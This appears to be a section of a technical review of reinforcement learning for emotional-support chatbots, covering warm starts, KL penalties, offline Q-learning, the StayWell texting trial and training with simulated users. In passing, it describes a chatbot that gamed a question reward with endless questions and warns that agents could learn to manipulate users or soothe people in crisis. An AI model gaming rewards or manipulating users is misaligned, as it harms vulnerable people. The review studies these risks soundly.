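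A model trained by imitation learns the gaps in its data as well as the skills. Mishra, Priya and Ekbal (2023), in *PAL to Lend a Helping Hand*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on two sets of counselling conversations. The larger set had 1,814 dialogues, translated from Hindi, with women and children who were victims of crime, and the smaller had 258 sessions on changing habits such as smoking and drinking. Annotators marked the client's emotion and how polite and empathetic the counsellor was. The model was then trained by reinforcement learning with eight rewards, six for politeness and empathy that suited the client's emotion and two for staying on topic without repetition. On the larger set, the share of replies with suitable politeness rose from 69.3% after the warm start to 73.7% after reinforcement learning, according to an automatic classifier. Human raters' score for avoiding repetition rose from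 3.10 to 3.68 out of 5.

Even after reinforcement learning, PAL handled short answers poorly. When a client gave several in a row, such as "Yes" or "I don't know", PAL asked about the problem for three or four turns and then became repetitive or inconsistent. Mishra and colleagues trace this to the training conversations, in which people mostly wrote at length. The gap is serious because an exhausted person may not type much. PAL's data also included all 258 sessions from the smaller set, 104 of which the set's creators had labelled as low-quality counselling.

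### Deleting empathy and learning to restore it

Developers who lack good examples can sometimes construct them. Sharma and colleagues built PARTNER to suggest edits to the replies that volunteers write on TalkLife, a peer-support platform. The volunteer would still decide what to send, which lowers the risk to the person asking for help. To learn by imitation, PARTNER needed many weak replies, each paired with a more empathic version. Only experts could write these pairs, and six graduate students in clinical psychology produced just 180, which the researchers kept for testing.

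To make the training pairs, the researchers used a classifier to score 3.33 million exchanges for empathy. They took replies that contained a highly empathic sentence, deleted that sentence, and trained the model to restore it from the user's post and the rest of the reply. For example, if a volunteer had told Ruth, "Being behind on two projects sounds exhausting. Have you talked to your manager?", the model would receive Ruth's post and the question, and learn to supply the first sentence.

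PARTNER then learned through REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. At each step the policy picks a place to insert or replace a sentence, or stops, and writes the new sentence. The loss is

−(r − b) · log p(edit)

where p(edit) is the probability the policy gave to that edit, r is its reward, and b is the average of the last 100 rewards. An edit that beats the recent average becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely. The reward combines the gain in empathy with fluency, coherence and how specific the reply is to the user's post.

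The classifier rates empathy from 0 to 6. PARTNER's edits raised the rating by an average of 0.75 after the warm start alone and by 1.64 after reinforcement learning. Part of this gain may not be real, because the same classifier, which is about 80% accurate, supplied both the reward and the test score. Word overlap with the experts' own rewrites, which is measured without the classifier, rose only from 0.128 to 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. Overlap is a crude measure, since two good replies can share few words, but clinical psychology students also preferred the experts' versions to PARTNER's 80–90% of the time.

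BART, another language model, was trained on the same constructed pairs but lowered empathy slightly, by 0.06. Improvement in the pairs means only adding a warm or understanding sentence, so a model trained on them does not learn to help Ruth draft an email. For safety, the researchers also removed posts containing phrases such as "commit suicide", so PARTNER had no practice with the most dangerous conversations.

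### Practising on a model of the user

When there are no records of how people react to an agent, it can train on simulated reactions. *Using Cognitive Models to Train Warm Start Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposes building the simulation from cognitive models, which are computer models of how people remember, learn and decide. The agent acts, the cognitive model produces a reaction and a reward, and the agent learns a starting policy before it interacts with real people.

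The clearest example is an agent that sends a limited number of phone notifications to encourage people to run. The researchers had plenty of data on when people ran, but none on when people chose not to or on the effect of a notification. They filled the gap with a model that combined the running data with psychological theories of memory and decision-making. The trained agent had more effect on behaviour than agents that ignored the user's situation. Studies with real users were still under way.

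Zhang and colleagues caution that cognitive models usually describe an average person, so the agent still has to adapt to each individual. They add that the agent can only be as good as the model it practised on, and may need extra assumptions if it changes how people think. Support agents are meant to change how people think, so this caution applies to them. Deciding whether to go for a run is also far simpler than answering a message about one's manager. For conversation, developers now mostly use language models to simulate the user, sometimes with psychological theory built in.

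### From one coach's sessions to a separate policy for each person

A small set of recordings can be enough to warm-start a policy that has few choices to make. In the robot coach described in *VITA* (Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes, 2023), GPT-3.5 writes the replies and the policy only picks one of three actions: summarise what the person has just shared, ask a follow-up question, or ask for another episode, such as a second thing they were grateful for that week.

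The state consists of 11 numbers that encode which exercise is in progress, how long the person spoke and stayed silent, what the robot did before, and whether a detector predicts a rupture (the person seems awkward or is reacting to a mistake by the robot). The reward is the sum of how pleasant the person's facial expression is compared with their baseline and how long they speak, adjusted to a common scale.

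For the warm start, Spitale and colleagues recorded a human coach working with five researchers from their own laboratory. The 5.5 hours of video yielded 748 samples. The system learned from these by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of each action in a given state and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Because the system learned from recordings, nobody was exposed to its early mistakes. Each new user then got a separate copy of the policy, which kept learning during their sessions.

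Seventeen employees of a technology company had four weekly sessions with the robot. The average reward was −2.80 in the second week, −3.16 in the third and −0.06 in the fourth. Spitale and colleagues attribute the rise to people speaking for longer, and read it as evidence that the policy adapted to each person. The evidence is weak because each session had only eight turns, which gave a personal policy 32 decisions to learn from. People may also have grown used to talking to a robot, and the exercise changed each week, so some exercises may have invited longer stories than others. The study had no comparison group with a fixed policy. One participant said she had adjusted the way she spoke to the robot, so participants may have done some of the adapting.

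The warm start also carried over a particular idea of success. The researchers included speech duration because their coach seemed to choose the next step based on how much a person had shared. Talking more is probably a good sign in a 15-minute exercise about happy memories, but in an agent that Ruth could open at any hour, the same reward would again favour keeping her talking.

### Starting from a general-purpose model

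SUPPORTER, PAL and PARTNER started from small models that could barely hold a supportive conversation. Newer systems start from a general instruction-tuned model, which its developer has already trained to follow requests. With a suitable prompt, such a model can offer Ruth comfort or a plan before it is trained on any counselling data.

An agent may do better without fine-tuning on support dialogues. In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on simulated users and scored how much each user's emotions and thinking improved. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with seven billion parameters, averaged 58.9. Four models that other groups had fine-tuned for counselling averaged between 29.5 and 40.2, but they date from 2023 and 2024, so their weaker underlying models may explain much of the gap.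 Two other methods, which fine-tune on support dialogues with added reasoning steps, scored 57.5 and 56.5. When the simulated users' needs changed in a different way, both methods dropped to about 42, and the general model dropped to 51.6.

Bo and colleagues still used a light warm start. They let the general model talk to simulated users, kept the replies that suited each user's current need for comfort or guidance, and fine-tuned the model on those. After reinforcement learning, the model averaged 79.1. This warm start needs no human supporters and doesn't copy their habits, but it can only strengthen what the model already does. *Echo-N1* (2025) instead fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on large sets of companion-style and role-playing dialogues before reinforcement learning. This makes the agent warmer, but it may also encourage people to treat the agent as a companion.

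In direct comparisons, the value of a warm start varies widely. *Empathy-R1* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 200 vetted examples to teach a model to reason about a person's emotions, beliefs and intentions before answering a long post. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) trained a support model that looks up examples of good counselling. Two related projects covered other kinds of dialogue. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) trained a model to ask questions that expose hidden disagreement between collaborators, and *PEARL* (2026) trained tutors that guide students with questions. In the table below, each row has its own scale, and a dash marks a missing comparison.

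| Work | Starting model | Warm start only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 0.246 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.262 |
| *ESCRAG-R1* | 7.12 | 8.14 | – | 8.35 |
| *Illusion of Alignment* | 28.0% | At most 38.1% | Barely above 28.0% | 51.8% |
| *PEARL* | 79.6 | 81.5 | – | 88.6 |

In *ESCRAG-R1* the warm start accounts for most of the improvement. In *Empathy-R1* it made the model worse at first, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the rigid format. Its final advantage over reinforcement learning alone was only 0.007 on a score that measures the variety of the replies and their overlap with human ones, so the result is weak evidence of how well the replies would support anyone. The most likely reason the benefit varies between studies is how often the starting model already does what the reward favours. A general model readily comforts people, so reinforcement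 learning can reward that behaviour from the first step. But it seldom asks the kind of probing question that exposes a hidden disagreement, so examples make a large difference when the reward favours such questions.

The quality of the examples matters too. In *Illusion of Alignment*, skipping a step that filtered the warm-start data lowered the final score from 51.8% to 43.8%. In *PEARL*, warm-start conversations with a poorly simulated student left the tutor at 79.4, slightly below its starting score. Conversations with a better simulated student led to the 81.5 shown in the table.

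### How the start limits the result

When training uses a KL penalty, even the best possible policy still depends on the starting policy, which is normally the warm-started model, as in *Empathy-R1*. In Korbak and colleagues' formula, the best policy is found by multiplying each starting probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

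The starting model reassures Ruth 60% of the time, suggests a practical step 35% of the time, and asks a challenging question, such as what she is afraid her manager will say, 5% of the time. The 5% figure is invented but plausible, because when Bo and colleagues had a separate judge rate five models for safety on five criteria, every model scored lowest on exploration and clarification.

With β at 0.1 and rewards of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the calculation is as follows.

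| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | Start × exp(reward/0.1) | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | 0.60 | 0.7 | 658.0 | 0.816 |
| Practical step | 0.35 | 0.6 | 141.2 | 0.175 |
| Challenging question | 0.05 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.009 |

This reward almost eliminates the question. Now suppose the developer finds a better reward, which gives the question 0.9 because it is the most useful reply. The question's weight rises to 405.2 and its final probability to 0.336. Reassurance is still the most likely reply, at 0.546, although its reward is 0.2 lower. For the two to be equally likely, the question's reward would have to be higher than that of reassurance by β · ln(0.60/0.05), or about 0.25.

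A different warm start changes the outcome even if the reward stays the same. If fine-tuning first raised the probability of the question to 0.20 and lowered that of reassurance to 0.45, the probability of the question would be 0.719 after reinforcement learning.

Lowering β also weakens the influence of the starting policy. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) used a value of 0.01 to train a support model. At that value the question would need a reward advantage of only 0.025, and with rewards of 0.9 and 0.7 it would receive nearly all the probability. But the formula describes the best possible policy, which training can reach only by trying replies. With 16 drafts per message, as in that paper, a question with a starting probability of 0.05 would appear among the drafts for 56% of messages. With four drafts, as used by Yao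 and colleagues and by Bo and colleagues, it would appear for 19%. If the starting probability were 0.001, the figures would be 1.6% and 0.4%, and a short training run might hardly ever reward the question. Lowering β is therefore a poor substitute for starting with a policy that already produces the replies people need.

### Choosing a warm start and checking it

A developer with access to a capable general model should probably begin by prompting it and checking its replies. For example, the developer could draw 16 replies to each of a few hundred realistic messages and have counsellors sort them into reassurance, practical help, questions and so on. If good replies of every kind turn up regularly, reinforcement learning can begin straight away or after light fine-tuning on the model's own best replies. In the related field of agents that search for and combine information, *Reinforcement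 Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) found that about half of the papers it surveyed skipped the warm start. Those that used one reported steadier early training and faster learning.

If one kind of reply is missing, the developer needs examples of it. A few hundred vetted examples can teach a format, as in *Empathy-R1*, but a skill such as asking a well-timed question may need more. Deleting sentences works when a classifier can find the part of the reply that contains the missing quality. Recordings of a single coach suit a policy with a few actions, and a cognitive model suits a narrow decision that psychologists understand well.

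*Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) found that the longer the warm start lasted, the less reinforcement learning added. When imitation kept too much weight throughout training, the model's outputs lost their variety and training collapsed. A developer can check for this loss of variety early by comparing several of the agent's replies to the same message. If the replies are nearly identical, their rewards will be too, and the agent will learn almost nothing from comparing them.

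A lower score straight after fine-tuning is harder to interpret. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), the warm start lowered the initial average score but made later training more stable. But *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), which trained models to recognise emotions, found that models that scored better after the warm start also tended to score better at the end of training. A small drop while the model learns a new format is therefore tolerable, but a large one is a reason to inspect the examples.

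A clearer warning is a training reward that rises while results on new cases do not. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), a small model that had first copied a stronger model's solutions earned more reward in training than a model with no warm start, but did no better on tasks it hadn't seen. The paper suggests that the model learned patterns specific to the training tasks by copying, and that reinforcement learning then amplified them. A support agent could similarly learn stock phrases that suit the problems in its training set, and reinforcement learning could make it use them more.

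The test cases should therefore include people and problems absent from the warm-start data, above all people in crisis. Sharma and colleagues removed posts that mentioned suicide, and Spitale and colleagues turned away eight of 25 volunteers because of their anxiety or depression scores. Both precautions protected people during the research, but they leave an agent untested on the users a bad reply could hurt most. A developer can work with clinicians to write test messages in the voice of these users, and check the warm-started model's answers before it talks to anyone.

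## Training on logged conversations and with real users

Once the warm-started agent passes such checks, it can learn from how people react to it. A developer can train it on recorded conversations, or let it keep learning while people use it so that it can try new replies and learn whether they work.

### From bus timetables to counselling

*Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (Shi and Yu, 2018) describes an early use of sentiment as a reward, unrelated to well-being, in a telephone service for bus information. The baseline system earned 20 points for completing the caller's request, lost 10 for failing and lost 1 for each turn. Shi and Yu replaced the fixed penalty per turn with a sentiment score wherever the caller showed signs of feeling, such as interrupting the system. The score was 10 times the probability that the caller felt positive, minus 5 times the probability that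 they felt negative, minus the probability that they felt neutral. With extra penalties for repeated questions and interruptions, the share of completed requests rose from 92.4% to 94.3%.

The callers were simulated, with sentiment copied from similar moments in real calls. In a simpler version, only 36% of turns had a matching moment and the rest got sentiment drawn at random, yet the success rate reached 93.8%. Callers rarely sounded positive (10 of 517 labelled turns), so the new reward mostly increased the penalty for each turn, which alone may explain much of the gain.

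Other researchers wanted to improve people's feelings over a whole conversation. For *Dialogue Model and Response Generation for Emotion Improvement Elicitation* (2019), Lubis, Sakti and colleagues recorded 60 sessions between a professional counsellor and 30 volunteers. In each session, the volunteer watched a video chosen to cause anger or sadness, and the counsellor then tried to help them recover. Afterwards, the volunteers watched the recording and moved a cursor to show how they had felt at each moment.

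The counsellor spent 48% of the conversation on understanding the volunteer and 41% on helping them feel better. Only 16% of the time spent on understanding dealt with the volunteer's emotions, while 40% dealt with the event in the video and 35% with related experiences in their own life. An agent that imitated this counsellor would ask Ruth more about her projects and her manager than about her feelings.

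### Why offline learning overrates unfamiliar replies

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded conversations, without collecting new ones during training. For *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) put a varied set of small chatbots online and collected 45,179 pairs of user messages and replies, after removing profanity and invalid messages. Much of the reward was based on the user's response. A model trained to predict emojis estimated the response's sentiment, and a count of strings such as "ha" and "lol" measured laughter. Six more terms covered the chatbot's own sentiment, its questions, its repetition and the similarity between its replies and the user's messages. The researchers chose these terms because they tended to be higher for replies that users had upvoted, which was not true of conversation length.

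Their starting point was Q-learning, which VITA also used. The network learns to make Q, its estimate of the future reward of action a in state s, satisfy

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers every action a′ available there. In this system an action was a single word or word fragment, chosen from a vocabulary of 20,000.

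Taking the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to give a value that is too high. Suppose every option is really worth 0, but the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten estimates will average about 1.5, and the highest of 20,000 about 4. The formula then passes this inflated value back to earlier states, where more errors can add to it. Estimates are least accurate for options that rarely or never appear in the data, so those options are the most likely to have the highest estimates. An agent that learns live would try such an option, get a poor reward and lower the estimate, but an offline agent can't test it.

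In one sample conversation, a chatbot trained this way asked a user, "where did you say to me?" It had learned to earn the reward for questions by asking only questions, at the maximum length.

Jaques and colleagues countered this with KL control, a word-by-word form of the KL penalty. Each choice earns

r/c + log p(a | s) − log π(a | s)

where p is the probability that the original language model gives to the word, π is the probability under the new policy, and c sets the strength of the penalty, like β in the usual objective. The second term makes improbable words expensive, and the third discourages the policy from putting all its probability on a few words. Suppose c is 2, a strange word has an overrated reward of 3 and an original probability of 0.00001, and an ordinary word has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2. If only the next word mattered, the best policy would choose the ordinary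 word more than 7,000 times as often, despite its lower reward.

They also estimated the next state's value five times, each time switching off different random parts of the network, and used the lowest estimate. Estimates tend to vary most where data are scarce, so this mainly lowers the unreliable ones.

The researchers recruited 80 new people online to test the chatbots. The table gives two scores. The first is the sum of five ratings for qualities such as fluency and empathy, and can range from 5 to 35. The second measures how positively users responded in the chat, in standard deviations from the average.

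| Chatbot | Users' ratings | Users' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning alone | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with KL control | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| KL control with a softened maximum | 11.30 | 0.25 |

KL control clearly improved on plain Q-learning, but the chatbots that drew the most positive responses still got lower ratings than the model they started from. The largest drop was in diversity, from 4.05 out of 7 to 2.65 and 2.30. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small dataset led the chatbots to repeat the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards.

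Training on one reward at a time gave a similar result. Of the eight chatbots trained this way, the one rewarded only for its own positive sentiment drew the most positive responses but received the lowest total rating, 12.05. People may simply have matched its positive tone. The chatbot rewarded for user sentiment had the highest conversation quality rating of the eight, 2.60 out of 7, which was still below the original model's 2.65.

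These networks had about 77 million parameters, and a current model would be much less repetitive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) applies the same idea to newer models, which learn from users' past conversations and from the feedback people write during a chat. It reports clear gains over strong baselines. Its training data were also fixed, although it proposes that deployed models keep learning from their conversations.

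### Rewriting a conversation after seeing how it went

If the supporters in a set of recordings never asked users like Ruth a useful question, offline learning has no good example to reinforce. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* addresses this by adding better examples. It relies on poor replies being easier to spot once the user's reaction is known.

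The researchers started with the same support conversations that SUPPORTER used. People had rated the strength of their negative emotion from 1 to 5 before and after each one. GPT-3.5 read each complete conversation, picked three places where the supporter could have said something better, and wrote replacements. In one conversation, a supporter had urged a student under pressure from their parents to get help, saying "make sure you do it". The replacement offered support for whatever the student decided and asked how they were feeling now.

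A second model then continued the conversation from the new reply, playing both people. The researchers trained it on the original dialogues because general models produced users who were too agreeable. They trained another version on the quarter of dialogues with the lowest rewards, so that some of the simulated users would be hard to help. A language model, given examples with real scores, scored each new conversation.

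The enlarged dataset was five times the size of the original. An offline algorithm used it to train an agent based on LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Like the method of Jaques and colleagues, the algorithm estimated the value of unfamiliar replies cautiously. It could also combine a good opening from one conversation with a good recovery from another.

Fifteen people then talked with each of five agents three times, in random order. They rated each agent from 1 to 5 on how comforting and helpful it was. The last column shows how far their rating of negative emotion fell during the conversation.

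| Agent | Comforting | Helpful | Fall in negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with a prompt | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Imitation of the best human conversations | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on wholly invented conversations | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Imitation of the best conversations in the enlarged dataset | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on the enlarged dataset | 3.5 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

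The agent trained on entirely invented conversations was just as comforting as the proposed agent but much less helpful, and negative emotion fell less. This supports the view that practical help can do more for someone's feelings than sympathy alone. The evidence is tentative because there were only 15 participants and the standard deviations in the last column run from 0.5 to 0.9. Participants also chose their problem from the original dataset and discussed the same one every time, so some were probably acting out distress they did not feel.

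The users' reactions to the rewritten replies are also guesses by a language model. The researchers applied the same method to persuading people to donate up to $2 to charity. With simulated donors, their agent raised $0.85 on average, against $0.64 for the next best. With real people, the figures were $0.57 and $0.52. The researchers attribute the larger gap in simulation to a higher share of unfriendly donors, so an agent's advantage can depend heavily on who is simulated.

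### Choosing a style from the user's face

An agent that learns while talking with users can begin with a small decision, such as which tone to use. *Adapting virtual agent interaction style with reinforcement learning to enhance affective engagement* (Tamantini, Umbrico and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual agent that asks people about their readiness to change a habit. GPT-4 phrases each question in either a neutral or an enthusiastic style, and the system learns which style suits the person.

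This is a bandit problem, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the agent repeatedly picks from a few options with unknown chances of success. A camera records the user's face, and a classifier assigns one of seven emotions to each frame. Each emotion has a value, such as 0.76 for happiness, 0 for a neutral face and −0.63 for sadness. The reward for a turn is the average value over its frames. A style succeeds if that average is at least as high as on the previous turn.

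The system picks styles by Thompson sampling. It keeps a Beta distribution for each style, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is, whose parameters are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one. At every turn it draws a random success rate from each curve and uses the style with the higher draw. If the enthusiastic style has succeeded three times and failed once, and the neutral style has succeeded once and failed twice, the system will choose the enthusiastic style five times in six. It still tries the other style occasionally, but less often as evidence builds up.

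The definition of success has two weaknesses. If the user smiles broadly on one turn and only slightly on the next, the second turn's style counts as a failure even though the user is still smiling. And if the user's face stays blank, every turn counts as a success for whichever style the system used. After four such turns in the enthusiastic style and one in the neutral style, the system would choose the enthusiastic style 71% of the time, although the user had shown no preference.

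Of the study's twenty participants, some answered the questions aloud to the adaptive agent and the others filled in a questionnaire on a screen. The two groups reported no significant difference in their experience. In the adaptive group, people who scored higher on psychoticism, a personality trait associated with being tough-minded and detached, tended to get the neutral style more often (correlation 0.70, p = 0.04). This suggests that the system's choice of style reflected something about its users, but a correlation from so few people could easily disappear in a larger study. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of adaptation, because one group spoke with an agent and the other read from a screen. A third group, speaking with an agent that kept to one style, would have helped separate the two effects.

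Changing the tone of a reply also doesn't change its substance. *Adaptive Interaction Style Modulation via Reinforcement Learning and Prompted Language Generation*, by Tamantini, Beraldo and colleagues, gives sample replies to a user who says, "I don't think this is helping me." The neutral reply thanks the user and suggests continuing to see how it goes. The enthusiastic one praises the user's honesty and also suggests continuing. A bandit could learn which reply gets the better facial expression, but neither reply includes a question about what is wrong.

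### StayWell: 60 days of text messages

The largest trial in this area involved hardly any conversation, but it tested mood-based learning on far more people. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, analysed results from 1,121 adults in the United States who used a programme called StayWell for 60 days. Every day a text message asked participants to rate their mood from 1 to 9. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three arms:

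- In the adaptive arm, an algorithm chose a daily tip from six categories, such as helpful thinking or coping with distress, or sent no tip. It also chose the time of day. Each morning it updated a separate statistical model for each person, with the aim of raising that person's mood rating.
- In the random arm, chance decided the category and the time.
- In the mood-monitoring arm, people received no tips, only the request for a rating and some general feedback on their answers.

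The researchers measured anxiety with the GAD-7 and depression with the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. In all, 949 people completed the questionnaires at the end.

| Arm | Depression before | Depression after | Change | Anxiety before | Anxiety after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 11.52 | 8.38 | −3.14 | 10.56 | 7.62 | −2.94 |
| Random | 10.89 | 8.39 | −2.50 | 9.81 | 7.71 | −2.10 |
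| Mood monitoring | 10.91 | 8.25 | −2.66 | 9.95 | 7.77 | −2.18 |

Across all arms, depression scores fell by 25% and anxiety scores by 24%. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that rating one's mood every day may itself help. That is possible, but every group received messages, so regression to the mean may explain much of the fall.

Adaptation added little, if anything. The differences between arms were not significant for depression (p = 0.234) and fell just short of significance for anxiety (p = 0.053). Scores fell most in the adaptive arm, but they also started highest there, and all three arms finished at almost the same level. Judging by the published averages, the adaptive arm's change in depression was probably between 1.2 points better and 0.3 points worse than that of the mood-monitoring arm, which makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. People in the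 adaptive arm also answered about 7 percentage points fewer of their mood requests than people who received no tips.

Among people who began with mild or minimal depression, scores fell by 1.18 points more in the adaptive arm than in the random arm. The researchers present this as a promising lead, but it came from one of four subgroup comparisons they made after seeing the main result. Its overall p-value of 0.021 is above the 0.0125 threshold set by a standard correction for four tests.

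The types of tip may have differed so little in their effect on mood that the algorithm had almost nothing to learn. Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing digital mental health*, examined the random arm, where tips were assigned by chance and the effect of each type could therefore be measured. On average, no type raised mood three hours later by more than 0.06 points on the nine-point scale. *The effect of cognitive behavioral therapy text messages on mood* also found no significant difference between types of message in two earlier StayWell trials.

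Averages can hide people who respond in opposite ways, and personalisation depends on such differences. Figueroa and colleagues found some, such as a link between tips on building skills and on relationships and better mood when people in poor or fair health received them in the morning. But each person's model had only about 46 ratings over the whole trial to guide its choice among seven options at three times of day. Even if a person's ratings varied by only 1 point around their average, reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 would take about 6,300 ratings with a given type of tip and as many without it.

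Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest pooling data across participants. Their adaptive arm would have supplied about 17,000 ratings, or 2,500 per option, still too few to detect an effect that small. Pooling would make more sense for messages with stronger effects.

### Symptom scores without patients

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Dynamic Strategy Generation in Personalized Psychological Counseling* (Chen and Zhen, 2025) reports a much more favourable result. Its system, RL-DSF, uses Q-learning to choose counselling strategies. The reward gives a weight of 0.5 to the user's emotional response, 0.3 to engagement and 0.2 to a score for how well the strategy worked. The abstract gives average falls of 1.1 points on the PHQ-9 and 0.6 on the GAD-7, and describes an evaluation on anonymised sessions from a mental health chatbot.

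The study's design does not support the claimed reductions. Chen and Zhen explain later in the paper that an algorithm assigned the scores within a synthetic dataset, and that they did not come from real patients. They write in their ethics statement that the study involved no human subjects, yet they also describe 300 user sessions over six weeks, with satisfaction ratings after each. They ran no significance tests, and their table of results with parts of the system removed contains what they call "assumed values".

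The figures are inconsistent too. The abstract gives a dropout rate of 5%, but a table gives 12% after the fourth session. The shares of the three counselling strategies add up to 125% for RL-DSF but 100% for every other system. The paper sometimes gives the fall in PHQ-9 scores as 1.1 points and sometimes as 1.1%.

The paper is best read as a proposal for a system. Even if the fall of 1.1 points were real, showing that the agent caused it would require a comparison group, because depression scores fell by more than twice as much among StayWell participants who received no tips.

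### Conditions for learning on live users

If a developer wants Ruth's agent to keep learning while she uses it, the developer should first get her consent to that specifically, because agreeing to use a chatbot is different from agreeing to let it try out replies and measure how she reacts. StayWell participants gave informed consent before they enrolled, and could leave by texting "Stop", as 54 did. The developer should also tell Ruth which signals the agent records and whether her messages will train later versions. If she declines, she should still be able to use a version that does not learn from her. This matters most when people come for help, since they may accept any terms to get it.

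The developer then has to limit what the agent may try. StayWell's algorithm could choose only from 192 messages that people had written and reviewed, so the worst it could do was send an unhelpful tip. An agent that writes its own replies has no such limit and can learn from user feedback to manipulate people. A sensible order is to train offline or on a simulated user, as in *Adapting conversational strategies in information-giving human-agent interaction*, test the fixed policy, and then let the agent learn from live conversations only by choosing among a few kinds of reply that counsellors have approved.

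The developer also has to check that the live system works as intended. *A Text Messaging Intervention (StayWell at Home) to Counteract Depression and Anxiety* reports that a coding error in an earlier StayWell trial sent everyone randomly chosen messages, so the planned test of reinforcement learning never took place. In the later trial, another error forced the researchers to discard data from 97 people in the adaptive arm. A daily comparison of the algorithm's choices with the messages actually sent would probably have caught both errors early.

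Experiments should stop when someone may be in danger. StayWell searched replies for words such as "die", "hurt" and "gun", and staff reviewed each alert within 24 hours. Of 20 alerts, 19 were false, including one for "San Diego", which contains "die". The other came from a person who, in reply to a tip about improving their mood, wrote that maybe they could just die. The lead researcher checked on them and sent crisis contacts.

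A keyword list can also miss people, such as someone who writes that they can't go on, and a day is too long to wait in an emergency. A live agent needs a better detector and an immediate response that clinicians have chosen in advance. The developer should exclude conversations that trigger the detector from the mood reward, or the agent could be rewarded for making a person in crisis sound calmer. The developer should still count these conversations when deciding whether to halt the trial, in case the agent's replies are making people worse.

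Finally, the trial has to be large enough to detect the effect being studied. With about 314 people per arm at the end, StayWell could reliably detect a difference of about 1.1 points in depression scores. Detecting a half-point difference would take about 1,500 per arm, or nearly 1,800 recruits per arm if the same proportion failed to complete the final questionnaire. Before running a trial that large, a developer can assign the approved kinds of reply at random for a few weeks and compare their effects. If the effects are similar, the developer should improve the replies before training an agent to choose between them.

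## Training with simulated users who report their emotions

StayWell's algorithm had too few mood ratings from each person to learn much. A simulated user, which is a language model playing a person with a problem, can supply a rating after every reply, and bad replies don't upset a real person. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used such ratings to train the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's average score in simulated support conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100. How much its support improved depends on what pleases the simulated users and whether the same replies would please real ones.

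### From a persona to a policy update

The simulated users come from SAGE, a framework for testing chatbots that Zhang, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025). To create a user, a language model expands a few personality traits and three lines of small talk into a persona with a name, an age, a job, hobbies and a way of speaking. It then writes a background story that covers what went wrong, who is involved and what the person has already tried. Each story follows one of eight hidden intentions, such as wanting advice or wanting praise, and specifies which kinds of reply will raise or lower this person's mood. The chatbot is not shown the persona or the story.

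Suppose Ruth is such a user, and her hidden intention is to hear that her late projects are not her fault. After each of the agent's replies, the simulator (usually a model called DeepSeek-V3) answers a fixed set of questions about what the agent meant, whether the reply suits Ruth's purpose and hidden intention, and what she thinks and feels about it. It then raises or lowers her emotion score, a running total between 0 and 100, by up to 10 points and writes her next message in a tone that matches the new score. Ruth says thank you and leaves if the score reaches 100, and she breaks off the conversation if it falls below 10. Otherwise the conversation continues for up to ten turns.

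The reward for the whole conversation is the final emotion score divided by 100, so upsetting Ruth and then comforting her earns nothing extra. If she starts at 40, as one user in a published example did, six replies that each add 10 points bring her to 100 and earn the full reward of 1.

Wang and colleagues compared two common algorithms for training the agent on this reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several conversations from the same scenario, four in this case. If they end with scores of 30, 50, 50 and 70, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is about 14, so the conversations receive advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training then makes the agent's words in the last conversation more likely and those in the first less likely. For proximal policy optimisation (PPO), they ran one conversation per scenario. PPO uses a second network to predict how well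 the agent will do, and reinforces words that led to a better result than predicted.

PPO and GRPO limit the size of each update. With a typical limit of 20%, if a word's probability starts at 0.10, the training objective gives no further credit for raising it above 0.12 in that update.

### Written reasoning and a stricter user

The researchers trained the agent on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 others. Some versions had to write out their reasoning, including a strategy for answering, before each reply, and received no reward if they didn't. In the table, a success is a conversation that raised the user's emotion score to 100, and a failure is one that ended with the score below 10.

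| Training | Written reasoning | Average score | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| PPO | No | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| PPO | Yes | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO | No | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
| GRPO | Yes | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |

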